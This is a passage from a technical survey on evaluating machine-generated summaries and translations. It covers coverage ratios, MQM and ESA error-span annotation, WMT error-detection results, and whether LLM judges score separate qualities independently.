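|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.240 | 0.232 |
| Coverage Ratio: people | 0.238 | 0.266 |
| Coverage Ratio: locations | 0.227 | 0.251 |
| Coverage Ratio: money | 0.210 | 0.293 |
| Coverage Ratio: dates | 0.185 | 0.230 |
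| Coverage Ratio: numbers | 0.273 | 0.306 |
| Coverage Ratio: negation | 0.107 | 0.120 |

BART led on ROUGE-L by 0.8 percentage points (the post gives this as 8) and trailed on all six types. The author attributes this to BART paraphrasing more, which brings its summaries closer to the references but loses details. That is possible, but the post doesn't measure paraphrasing. It also doesn't compare the lengths of the summaries, and a longer summary has more chances to mention a date or a sum of money.

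The author also ran both models with each of three added instructions, such as one to preserve numbers. Across the eight combinations of model and prompt, higher ROUGE-L went with lower coverage for four of the six types. This adds little to what the table shows, because eight data points are few and much of the pattern may just be the difference between the two models again. In a follow-up post that considered all the prompts, the author found no clear winner for people or negation.

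The post also concludes that prompting moves a model's capacity from one type of content to another without increasing it. The instruction to preserve numbers raised BART's ratio for numbers, while the one about negation had no detectable effect. But neither model had been trained to follow instructions, and both process a prompt as part of the article. Results from two old models on one dataset are weak evidence about summarisers in general, and even weaker evidence about how current ones respond to prompts.

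### What the ratio measures

The formula can be checked without any model. Suppose the summaries keep a type in a share *r* of the documents that contain it, and never add it to the others. Writing h(q) for the entropy of an event with probability q,

I(X; Y) = h(p × r) − p × h(r)

When *p* and *r* are both 0.5, this is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311, and dividing by an entropy of 1 leaves it unchanged. When *p* is 0.95 and *r* is still 0.5, it is 0.998 − 0.95 = 0.048, and dividing by an entropy of 0.286 gives 0.17.

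| Sources that contain the type | Recall | Coverage Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.31 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.17 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 1 |
| 95% | 100% | 1 |

The top three rows have the same recall but very different ratios because how much we can learn from a gap in the summary depends on how common the type is. If half of all articles contain a date and half of those dates survive, 33% of summaries without a date come from articles that have one. If 95% of articles contain a date and half still survive, the figure is 90%, so we learn very little about the article from the gap. This is why a common type that survives 70% of the time gets a slightly lower ratio than a less common type that survives 50% of the time.

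The ratio isn't lower just because a content type is common, since dividing by the entropy already adjusts for that. As the bottom row shows, the ratio is 1 if the model includes the type exactly when the source does. It falls only when the model drops the type from some summaries or adds it to summaries of sources that lack it. If every summary contained a date whether or not the article did, the ratio would be 0, even with perfect recall. The post's claim that a model which always includes a very common type will have high recall but only a modest ratio, because the task was easy, therefore also needs qualifying.

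Two models can still be compared on the same articles and the same type. As long as neither model adds the type where it doesn't belong, the one with the higher recall has the higher ratio. If half of the articles mentioned money, ratios of 0.210 and 0.293 would mean that BART kept it in about 36% of those articles and DistilBART in about 48%. Comparisons between types are unsafe, though, so BART's ratios of 0.107 for negation and 0.273 for numbers don't show which it kept more often.

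Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, avoid the difficulty by reporting the two quantities separately. Their categories are questions that most texts of a certain kind answer, such as what condition a clinical trial treated. They measure how much of each answer is kept in summaries of 10 to 200 words, and average only over documents that answer the question. A separate column gives the share of documents that do. Only 26% of their trial reports discussed adverse effects, but when a report did, the summaries usually kept some of that information. The Coverage Ratio would have merged these two facts.

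### Present but wrong

A more serious limitation of the Coverage Ratio is that it does not measure whether details are correct. Software and search patterns detect only whether a text contains each type of detail, so any sum of money counts. Candidate A's incorrect fine of 9 million euros gets the same credit for "money" as the correct amount would. A summary that keeps only one of an article's ten figures also gets full credit.

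Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, score entities, relations and quantities separately by comparing the values themselves across the source, the reference and the candidate. A quantity matches if it is identical, within 5%, or derivable by arithmetic from figures in the source, such as a half-year total from two quarters. Their motivating example is a summary that names the right buyer in a takeover but gives the price as $4.2 billion instead of $2.8 billion. The average correlation between the three scores was 0.148, so a summary's accuracy on names poorly predicted its accuracy on figures.

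The scores can mislead readers who don't know the formula. Applied to the amount of the Acme fine alone, the quantity formula gives 0.30 to candidate A and 0.50 to a candidate with the right figure, although the scale nominally runs from 0 to 1. The formula partly counts a detail that appears in both the source and the candidate as "over-focus", even when the reference also contains it. The ranking is right, but a reader who saw 0.50 would probably conclude that half of the figures were wrong.

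### Which losses matter

A profile that shows 40% of dates missing doesn't show whether readers needed those dates. Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving What Matters*, have a language model label each fact in the source as a main point or a supporting detail. Their score for facts rewards main points and penalises details:

fact score = share of main facts kept × (1 − share of supporting facts kept)

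Fahimi and colleagues score questions in the same way, and add a third score for the properties of people, products and other entities. On 445 contracts, eight models' average marks from an LLM judge for avoiding invented content spanned only 0.002, while their entity scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. A wide range makes models easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that they are ranked correctly, and the researchers have yet to compare their scores with people's preferences. On a set of software screenshots, human-written summaries had a lower fact score than those from seven of the eight models. The formula also creates new ties. A summary with every main fact and half of the details scores 0.5, as does one with half of the main facts and no details.

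Past human choices can show which content is important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check summaries of hospital records for omissions. The paper cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital stays to predict which sentences from the notes clinicians would reflect in their own summaries. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the candidate summary covers them.

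Two clinicians then reviewed ten suspected omissions per summary for 25 patients. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model had judged importance instead. Because the model is trained on past summaries, it will also learn to ignore anything important that clinicians habitually left out.

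## Marking errors in the text

Fact counts and content profiles show what a text includes, but a translation can keep every fact and still be clumsy or ungrammatical. To catch both content and language errors, translation researchers have an annotator compare the candidate translation with the source, highlight each faulty stretch of text (an "error span") and record how serious the error is.

### From marks to a score

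The most widely used scheme is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a general catalogue of translation errors that came out of European Union research projects in the 2010s. Users adapt it to their needs, and translation researchers mostly follow the version in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). Annotators see the whole document and give every error a type and a severity. The main types are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (conventions such as date formats). A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a matter of taste.

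A major error carries a penalty of 5 points and a minor one 1 point (0.1 for punctuation), as in Lim and colleagues' study. Neutral marks carry no penalty, and a segment too garbled to annotate is penalized 25 points. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so 25 is also the maximum penalty, and a long paragraph with twelve major errors scores the same as one with five.

Suppose the Acme candidates are translations of a German sentence. A new candidate, F, reads: "The court did fine the Acme company a sum of 5 million euros on the Monday for the selling of unsafe toys". An annotator might mark five awkward phrases in it as minor errors.

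| Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | Marked errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ("9" for "5") | 0.923 | "9": accuracy, major | 5 |
| B ("dangerous" for "unsafe") | 0.923 | none | 0 |
| F (five awkward phrases) | 0.686 | five: style, minor | 5 |

MQM separates A from B, which ROUGE could not do, and the mark on "9" shows an editor what to fix. But A and F have the same total score, although all of F's facts are correct. Under the weights that WMT adopted in 2026 (10 and 2.5), F would rank below A.

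Freitag and colleagues chose the 5-to-1 ratio on statistical grounds, not by asking readers how much each kind of error bothered them. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and picked the one that best combined a stable ranking of systems with an ability to tell them apart.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators still highlight errors and label them major or minor, but they don't classify them by type, and they set the overall mark themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. An annotator who cares most about facts can give F 80 and A 40, but nobody can work out exactly how much each error contributed to the mark. At WMT in 2025, annotators used ESA for fourteen language pairs and MQM for two.

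### Experts and crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues tested MQM on translations from WMT 2020, where the original human ratings had placed some machine translations above human ones. Professional translators marked errors in ten translations of each English-to-German and Chinese-to-English test document, two or three of them by people. Crowd workers and a separate group of professionals also rated the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. These are some of the English-to-German ranks.

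| Translation | WMT's ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Human P rose from last place to third. In Chinese to English, where WMT had used crowd workers, one human translation rose from last of the nine translations WMT had rated to second of ten, and the system DiDi_NLP fell from second to ninth.

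The professionals who only gave a score from 0 to 6 produced almost the same rankings as error marking did. In English to German, the two methods differed only in the order of two neighbouring systems, and in Chinese to English only by a tie. The raters' expertise therefore probably contributed much more to these changes than the error marking, at least for ranking systems.

The marks were more useful for showing how the translations differed. In Chinese to English, human translations lost about 2.8 points per segment to major errors and machine translations lost 4.3 to 5.1, while all ten sets of translations, human and machine, lost between 0.74 and 0.82 to minor errors. The human translations therefore scored better entirely because they had fewer major errors. In English to German, eTranslation ranked first of the seven machine systems for fluency but fourth for accuracy.

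The study also found that most automatic metrics agreed better with the MQM rankings than WMT's own human ratings did, and that metrics based on embeddings could outperform crowd workers. A metric that had seemed poor because it disagreed with crowd workers may therefore have been right. The exact correlations are uncertain because the study covered only ten translations per language pair, but the human translations' rise to the top in both languages is unlikely to be due to chance.

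### Programs that mark errors

Two kinds of program are designed to mark errors automatically. MaTESe and xCOMET are taggers, trained on MQM annotations to label the parts of a translation that contain errors. xCOMET, which has versions with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters, also predicts an overall score. Taggers depend on annotated examples, which are scarce for many languages. *TTLab at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a tagger for dialectal Arabic that had only about 1,100 training sentences.

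The other kind, which includes GEMBA-MQM, prompts a language model to list the errors. Small models can now produce similar lists. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, MQM marks, suggested corrections and a fully corrected translation from a single prompt.

Language models are bad at stating where an error is. In Apple's study *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, four models quoted each error and gave its start and end positions. At least 80% of the positions didn't match the quoted words. The researchers searched for the quoted words instead and took the first match, which can be the wrong place if a phrase occurs twice. Google's GemSpanEval, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), avoids this by also quoting some of the surrounding text.

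#### Scores that come with explanations

A list of errors is also supposed to explain a score. In one recent design, a language model quotes each error, explains it and rates its severity from 1 to 5, then gives the text an overall score from 1 to 5. Because the model writes the list first, the list can influence the score. Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested whether it does. They edited the lists that three open models had written about summaries and stories, left the texts unchanged, and had the models score the texts again.

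The marks often stayed the same when the list of errors changed. In one test, deleting all but one of the listed errors changed only 32% to 37% of the marks. The researchers also added a maximum-severity error covering the entire text, with a note that it completely compromised the quality. Depending on the model and dataset, this changed 19% to 44% of the marks for stories and 24% to 71% of those for summaries. The models' marks depended more on how serious an explanation sounded than on the severity number beside it.

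Leaving the score unchanged may have been correct in some cases, since the models still had the text and the added error was false. Even so, a user can't assume that the listed errors explain the score. In TIGERScore, an earlier metric, they do, because the score is the sum of a penalty for each error, as in MQM. According to Terentowicz and colleagues, this makes its scores agree less well with human judgments.

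### The 2025 error-detection task

WMT tests programs on the errors themselves as well as on scores. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues compared each program's marks with an annotator's, character by character. A character that both had marked earned one point if they agreed on the severity and half a point if they didn't. With the points summed over the whole test set,

precision = points / characters that the program marked

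recall = points / characters that the annotator marked

and F1 is their harmonic mean, as in ROUGE.

Suppose an annotator marks the "9" in candidate A as a major error, and a program marks "9 million euros", also as major. The program has found the right error, but only one of the 15 characters it marked matches, so its precision is 1/15, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 12.5%. If it had called the error minor, its F1 would be 6.25%. A program can therefore get a low F1 because it marks spans that are too wide, even if it misses no errors.

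GemSpanEval averaged 13.5% over sixteen language pairs, the best of the three main submissions. The larger xCOMET reached 12.6%, and AIP, which has OpenAI's reasoning models insert tags around the errors, reached 11.6%. For fourteen of the pairs, WMT had a second set of human marks to compare with the first.

| Translation from and to | GemSpanEval | AIP | Second human annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
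| English to Maasai | 35.4% | 28.3% | 93.4% |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 20.6% | 4.6% | 78.0% |
| Czech to German | 10.0% | 15.1% | 35.0% |
| English to Ukrainian | 4.1% | 9.0% | 36.9% |
| English to Chinese | 6.1% | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| English to Japanese | 5.9% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Average of the 14 pairs | 13.0% | 11.7% | 40.0% |

(Lavie and colleagues give the human average as 47.5%, but their figures for the fourteen pairs average 40.0%.)

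The highest human figures don't show that people agree about exactly where errors are. Many of the Maasai translations were so bad that annotators marked the whole segment. In Egyptian Arabic, the Apple researchers estimate that 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. People marked these as entirely wrong and scored them 0. The language models in the Apple study gave them high scores, although they were told to score the wrong variety as 0. Serbian and Bhojpuri had similar problems with the wrong script or language. On the ten remaining pairs, the second human annotation averages 27.1% and GemSpanEval 10.1%. People are still well ahead, but by 17 points instead of 27.

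#### A measure that counts errors equally

Measuring recall by counting characters gives long errors more weight. Suppose an annotator marks all of one 70-character sentence as wrong, and only the "9" in another. A program that finds only the bad sentence has a recall of 70/71, or 99%, and one that finds only the "9" has a recall of 1%. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) proposes pairing each of the program's spans with at most one of the annotator's, calculating each pair's overlap, and averaging over errors instead of characters. Both programs then have a recall of 50%.

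Perrella and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on whether evaluators pool all the errors in a test set or calculate an F1 for each translation and average those. Under the new measure, one version of AutoLQA, a system from the translation company Phrase, ranked last of thirteen with pooling and first with averaging. This happens because a program gets an F1 of 1 on a translation without errors if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. In the MQM test sets they used, between 19% and 77% of translations had no errors, so a program can get a high average by marking very little. When they deleted some of a program's marks at random, its average went up.

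With pooling, they compared four language models with people on older data that three annotators had marked. They used one set of annotations as the standard and the other two to measure how well people do.

| Test set | First human | Second human | Best of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 43.6% | 41.3% | 31.1% |
| English to German, 2023 | 36.7% | 38.2% | 32.4% |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 27.5% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
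| Chinese to English, 2023 | 39.8% | 42.1% | 40.0% |

Here the best models come close to people in two of the four sets. Choosing the best of four overstates the models' performance a little, and some of these annotations may have been in their training data. But Perrella and colleagues suspect that the human figures for 2025 are too high, because the same person may have marked some translations twice. The true gap between models and people is probably smaller than in WMT's 2025 averages.

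On the same data, programs had earlier matched or beaten people at predicting scores. Perrella and colleagues suggest that marking spans is a stricter test. If a program overlooks the "9" in candidate A and wrongly marks "Monday" as a major error, it still deducts the correct 5 points, so the score doesn't reveal either mistake.

#### The task in 2026

WMT adopted the new measure for 2026 but changed it to reflect severity. A major error now counts four times as much as a minor one, and a program gets partial credit if it finds an error but misjudges its severity. The scores will therefore not be comparable with those from 2025. The scores that teams saw on the competition website don't indicate the final results, because WMT calculated them against the marks of a simple baseline program instead of people's. The organisers' findings paper has a subtitle about competitive open models, but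 it covers three tasks and doesn't show whether those models were competitive at finding errors.

### Disagreement between annotators

Two people marking errors in the same translation often mark different things. In the Apple study's analysis of MQM data from WMT 2023, the F1 between human annotators was 51% even when any overlap between two spans counted as a match. It fell to 45% when both had to call the error major and to 33% when both had to call it minor. Annotators are therefore least consistent on minor errors, which matter most for ranking the best systems.

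Agreement was lower still when the type of error also had to match.

| Type of error | Between people | Best of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 37% | 37% |
| Omission | 36% | 30% |
| Punctuation | 28% | 6% |
| Awkward phrasing | 19% | 13% |
| Grammar | 18% | 19% |
| Unsuitable for the context | 7% | 6% |

These figures are an argument against using MQM to profile a single text by type of error. They are a weaker argument against profiling whole systems, because some of the disagreement averages out over thousands of segments. They also make it look sensible to drop the error types, as ESA does.

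Low agreement can also reveal careless work. Scores from two rounds of professional annotation on Apple's own test set were almost uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, for English to Hindi and English to Thai. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something had gone wrong in the other. The researchers propose using language models to flag such rounds for review.

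### Errors with no place in the text

Candidate C leaves out the amount of the fine, so annotators have nothing in it to highlight. Apple's annotators could highlight the missing words in the source instead. Under ESA at WMT in 2025, annotators recorded omissions with a separate mark, and agreement between people on these marks was only 20% F1. The four language models scored between 7% and 15%.

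WMT's 2026 format has a single field for omissions, which a program fills in as none, minor or major. Candidate D omits both the date and the fact that the toys were unsafe. A program using this format can report that something is missing, but not what or how many things. AIP's method is more precise because it can insert an empty tag where the missing words belong. A checklist of facts from the source is still better for finding omissions.

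Inconsistencies are also hard to mark. If a translation calls a product by one name in its first paragraph and another in its fourth, each name may be acceptable alone, but using both is an error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a program that looks for such errors but leaves them out of its list of spans when it can't assign them a single position.

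### The cost of expert marks

Freitag and colleagues needed more than 100,000 annotated segments for just two language pairs. Each professional marked about 7,000 segments for English to German or 10,000 for Chinese to English. For specialised texts, few people are qualified to do the work at all. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had specialists mark 60 machine translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. They looked only for errors of terminology and accuracy, added a critical severity worth 25 points, and adjusted for length:

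score = 100 − 100 × points lost / words

With this adjustment, one major error lowers the score to 97.7 in a 215-word passage but to 61.5 in a 13-word sentence like candidate A.

The translations averaged 95.2 for a work of medical theory and 79.9 for a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English before. The lower average came mainly from two passages full of rare terms, which the models translated very badly. The other recipe passages scored within 4 points of the theoretical work. None of the seven automatic metrics that Zainaldin and colleagues tried could distinguish between the good translations, so the specialists provided information that the metrics could not.

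Programs can save some of that time by marking errors first and leaving people to correct the marks. The Apple study cites one experiment in which this cut the cost of ESA by 24%, mostly by letting annotators skip segments that seemed free of errors, and another in which it cut the time for MQM by up to 12%. In the first experiment, annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with help and 0.5 without it, and they agreed with one another more when they had help. They may have agreed more partly because they accepted the same suggestions, in which case they would also share the program's mistakes.

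## Scoring each quality separately

Marking every error in a text takes a lot of expert time. A quicker way to find out what is wrong is to have a person or a program score each aspect of the text separately, such as fluency or factual consistency, instead of giving one total.

### Four aspects of a summary

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had people score summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, written by 16 systems, from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

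- coherence: the sentences build into a well-organised whole
- consistency: the source supports every statement
- fluency: each sentence is grammatical and well formed
- relevance: the summary contains only important information from the source

Five crowd workers and three people who had written about summarisation scored every summary. The two groups used the scales differently, as shown by two summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover. One gets facts wrong, saying, for example, that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The other is accurate but repeats words, as in "camera camera camera".

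| Summary | Raters | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Wrong facts | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Repeated words | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Repeated words | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

You can see the main fault in each summary from the experts' scores, while the crowd workers' scores hardly vary. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers' overall opinion of a summary influenced all four scores. Across the whole collection, the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated.

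The experts didn't agree well at first either, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Their agreement rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their largest disagreements, but they could see one another's scores during the review, which may explain part of the rise. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports that agreement was about zero among annotators who used the same four aspects, so the researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

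Separate scores are useful when the ratings are sound. The experts gave Fast-abs-rl 4.67 for consistency and 2.38 for coherence, while GPT-2 got 3.40 for consistency and 3.63 for coherence. Fast-abs-rl wrote accurate but disjointed summaries, and GPT-2 wrote smoother ones with more errors.

A metric can predict an aspect well without measuring it. The average length of the passages that a system copied from the article had a Kendall's tau of 0.65 with the experts' consistency scores, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1. Copied sentences nearly always agree with their source, so the length of the copied passages predicts consistency, even though measuring it doesn't involve checking any facts.

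Relevance also covers two faults, leaving out important content and including unimportant content. *FFCI* (Koto, Baldwin and Lau, 2020) scores these separately.

| Aspect | What the evaluator checks | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | whether the facts agree | the source |
| Focus | how much of the candidate's content is in the reference | the reference |
| Coverage | how much of the reference's content is in the candidate | the reference |
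| Inter-sentential coherence | whether each sentence follows naturally from the one before | the candidate itself |

A candidate that says only that the court fined Acme, and says it twice, has good focus but poor coverage. One that gives every fact in the reference and then describes Acme's headquarters has good coverage but poor focus.

Focus is a form of precision and coverage a form of recall, so Koto and colleagues could score them with existing metrics, including BERTScore's precision and recall. For coherence, they adapted a model that predicts whether one sentence follows another. But in Deutsch and Roth's analysis, shared facts contributed little to BERTScore's recall, so using it to score coverage doesn't make it a measure of shared facts.

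### From a question to a score

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, introduced UniEval, a language model that they trained to answer one yes-or-no question per aspect. For coherence, the question is whether the candidate is a coherent summary of the document. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

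score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. For fluency and consistency, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results.

Human ratings are expensive, so Zhong and colleagues trained UniEval on reference summaries, for which the right answer was "yes", and on damaged copies, for which it was "no". Each aspect had its own kind of damage:

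- coherence: replace one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary
- consistency: change names or numbers, or swap words for their opposites
- fluency: repeat, delete or shuffle a few words
- relevance: replace several sentences with sentences from similar summaries

One example is a summary about the footballer Harry Kane, made of three well-written sentences that have little to do with one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, experts gave it 1.00 for fluency and 0 for coherence, and UniEval gave it 0.92 and 0.04. Its ROUGE-1 score was 0.44, which doesn't show that the summary was fluent but incoherent.

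LLM judges need no such training. G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, built on GPT-4, uses one prompt per aspect. The prompt defines the aspect and lists steps for judging it, which the language model has written beforehand. The model then gives a mark, usually from 1 to 5. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the final score is the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability that the model assigns to each:

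score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

If the model gives a 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.6 and a 5 a probability of 0.3, the probability-weighted score is 4.2. Two texts that would both have received a 4 can therefore get different scores, which reduces the ties that hurt LLM judges at WMT in 2025. Some providers don't reveal these probabilities. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimated them by running the same prompt 20 times and counting how often each mark came up.

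Their prompt also contains a rubric that defines each mark from 0 to 4. An answer that is moderately relevant but has inaccuracies gets a 2, and one that matches the reference apart from minor omissions gets a 3. Candidate A, which states the wrong fine, would probably get a 2. Candidate C, which leaves out the size of the fine, would get a 3 if the judge considered that a minor omission. So whoever wrote the rubric decided that errors are worse than omissions. With this prompt, the judge gives one mark for both content and writing style, so a "G-Eval score" isn't always a score for a single aspect.

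A checklist replaces the scale with several yes-or-no questions. CheckEval (2025) starts from questions written by people for each aspect. The simplest score is the share of questions answered "yes". If a consistency checklist for the Acme story asked about the court, the company, the amount, the day and the reason, candidate A would fail only the question about the amount and get 4 out of 5. If the amount counted double, it would get 4 out of 6.

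Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024), in *Check-Eval*, describe a different method with almost the same name. A language model generates a checklist and then applies it to the candidate, with or without a reference. The paper reports that this method agrees with human ratings better than G-Eval does. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a tool that combines ten published checklist methods, argues that yes-or-no answers are less subjective than marks on a scale. That is convincing for a question about the size of a fine, but less so for whether a summary is well organised, because the judge still has to decide how much disorder is too much.

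### Cheaper scorers

A separate prompt for each aspect multiplies the cost of an LLM judge. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained small models, which they call OmniScore, to imitate one. GPT-4.1 first scored about 539,000 texts from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. The texts included translations, summaries, answers and chat replies. An OmniScore model converts a text and its context into one vector, and four small output layers each calculate a number *x* from that vector. The score for an aspect is then

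score = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−x))

This keeps every score between 1 and 5 and makes the score 3 when *x* is zero. Unlike many LLM judges, the model always gives the same text the same scores. The researchers tested several versions on 8,617 texts that people had rated.

| Scorer | Average error | Within one point | Seconds per 1,000 texts | Cost per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniScore, 335 million parameters | 0.78 | 74% | 3.24 | $0.03 |
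| OmniScore, 32 million parameters | 0.80 | 73% | 0.33 | $0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.01 | 70% | 312 | $0.35 |

The savings are large, but the errors are hard to interpret. The human ratings averaged 4.33, so a program that gave every text 4.33 would have an average error of at most 1.1 points, and probably much less. A small average error is therefore weak evidence that OmniScore can distinguish good texts from bad ones.

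The training scores are also doubtful for summaries. GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62 for informativeness, while people gave test summaries from the same collection an average of 4.24. Alam and colleagues report strong overall agreement between GPT-4.1 and people, but a model trained on these scores will probably underrate summaries. The larger OmniScore model had its highest error on summaries (1.09), the only task on which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better (0.91).

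Lai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *DIFFSCORE*, get several scores from one model without asking it any questions. They hide random words and measure how much probability the model assigns to the right ones:

- fluency: hide words in the candidate and don't show the source
- faithfulness: hide words in the candidate and show the source
- coverage: hide words in the source and show the candidate

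With the Acme source in view, the model should expect "5" where candidate A has "9", which lowers the faithfulness score. But ordinary, fluent wording is easy to predict with or without the source, so the faithfulness score rewards fluency too. The researchers propose subtracting one from the other:

source-dependent score = faithfulness score − fluency score

They describe the result as strictly independent of fluency. Subtraction alone doesn't guarantee that. Writing *F* for the faithfulness score and *L* for the fluency score,

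Cov(F − L, L) = Cov(F, L) − Var(L)

This is zero only if *F* rises by one point, on average, for each point that *L* rises. The tests on summaries used the faithfulness score without the subtraction.

### Whether the separate scores are separate

UniEval's results include a simple test of whether its scores measure separate qualities. Zhong and colleagues trained four versions of the model, each on only one aspect, and calculated the Spearman correlations between each version's scores and the SummEval experts' ratings of all four aspects.

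| Trained to judge | Human coherence | Human consistency | Human fluency | Human relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.546 | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | 0.433 | 0.236 |
| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | 0.463 |

The consistency and fluency versions each did best on their own aspect. The relevance version predicted human ratings of coherence better than human ratings of relevance, and almost as well as the coherence version did. Their similar training data probably explain this, because one model learned to detect a single replaced sentence and the other learned to detect several.

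Correlations like these can't show whether a judge relies on the wrong aspect. If fluent summaries are usually accurate, a judge that scored only fluency would still agree fairly well with human ratings of consistency. It would mainly misjudge texts like candidate A, which is fluent but wrong.

#### CorrGap

Li and Chaturvedi (2026) based a measure called CorrGap on this idea in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. CorrGap tests how much a judge's scores for a target aspect depend on the other aspects.

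1. They convert the human scores for each aspect to percentiles, because people use the scales differently. Most summaries get nearly full marks for fluency, for example, but not for relevance.
2. For each text, they calculate the distance between its percentile on the target aspect and its average percentile on the other aspects. A summary at the 20th percentile for consistency and an average of 80 on the rest has a distance of 60.
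3. Among texts with the same human score on the target aspect, they put the half with the larger distances in a mismatched group and the other half in a matched group.
4. They calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores within each group.

CorrGap = |correlation in the matched group − correlation in the mismatched group|

They report the gap in hundredths, so correlations of 0.50 and 0.30 give a CorrGap of 20. They split the texts separately at each human score, which gives the two groups nearly the same spread of quality and keeps range restriction from producing a gap by itself.

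To check the measure, they needed a judge whose scores should depend very little on other aspects of the text. They chose FActScore, which checks a text fact by fact, so awkward sentences or poor organisation should hardly affect it. On the SummEval summaries, they compared it with a general LLM judge that writes a short analysis before scoring consistency.

| Language model | CorrGap, FActScore | CorrGap, general judge |
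|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.0 | 22.4 |

The general judge's gap was statistically significant with all three models, and FActScore's was not significant with any. This is the best evidence that mismatched texts are not just harder to score, since that difficulty should have affected FActScore's scores too. Human annotators also agreed with one another about equally often in the two groups.

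Li and Chaturvedi then tested 24 combinations of a language model and a judging method. The methods were G-Eval, a judge that writes an analysis first, and a debate between a grader and a critic. In 22 combinations, the gap was significant for all four SummEval aspects, and in the other two it was significant for three. Wherever a gap was significant, the judge was less accurate on the mismatched texts, as expected if other aspects were influencing its scores.

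For the judges that write an analysis, the average gap with the three models above was 34.2 for fluency, 31.8 for coherence, 22.4 for relevance and 20.5 for consistency. The gap was generally smaller on other kinds of text. On stories, for example, it was about 5 for relevance, coherence and empathy, but 17.9 for engagement. The dependence was also often stronger among good summaries. With Llama 3.3 70B, the average gap was 10.6 for summaries with low human scores on the target aspect and 32.2 for those with high ones. Separate scores may therefore be least independent for the texts that good systems now produce.

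A small gap isn't always a good sign, because a judge that scored at random would have a correlation of about zero in both groups and so a gap of about zero. Llama 3.1 8B in a debate had one of the smallest average gaps in the study, 11.9, but was also one of the least accurate judges. GPT-5.4 mini best combined accuracy and independence, but its average gap on SummEval was still 20.3. The study didn't include the largest models now available, and the larger models it did test didn't consistently have smaller gaps.

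#### Attempts to reduce the gap

As a remedy, Li and Chaturvedi tried adding the other aspects' definitions to the prompt and telling the judge not to base its score on those aspects. They also tried having the judge score every aspect in one reply, and tested their own method, DimCheck. These are the average gaps over four collections of texts.

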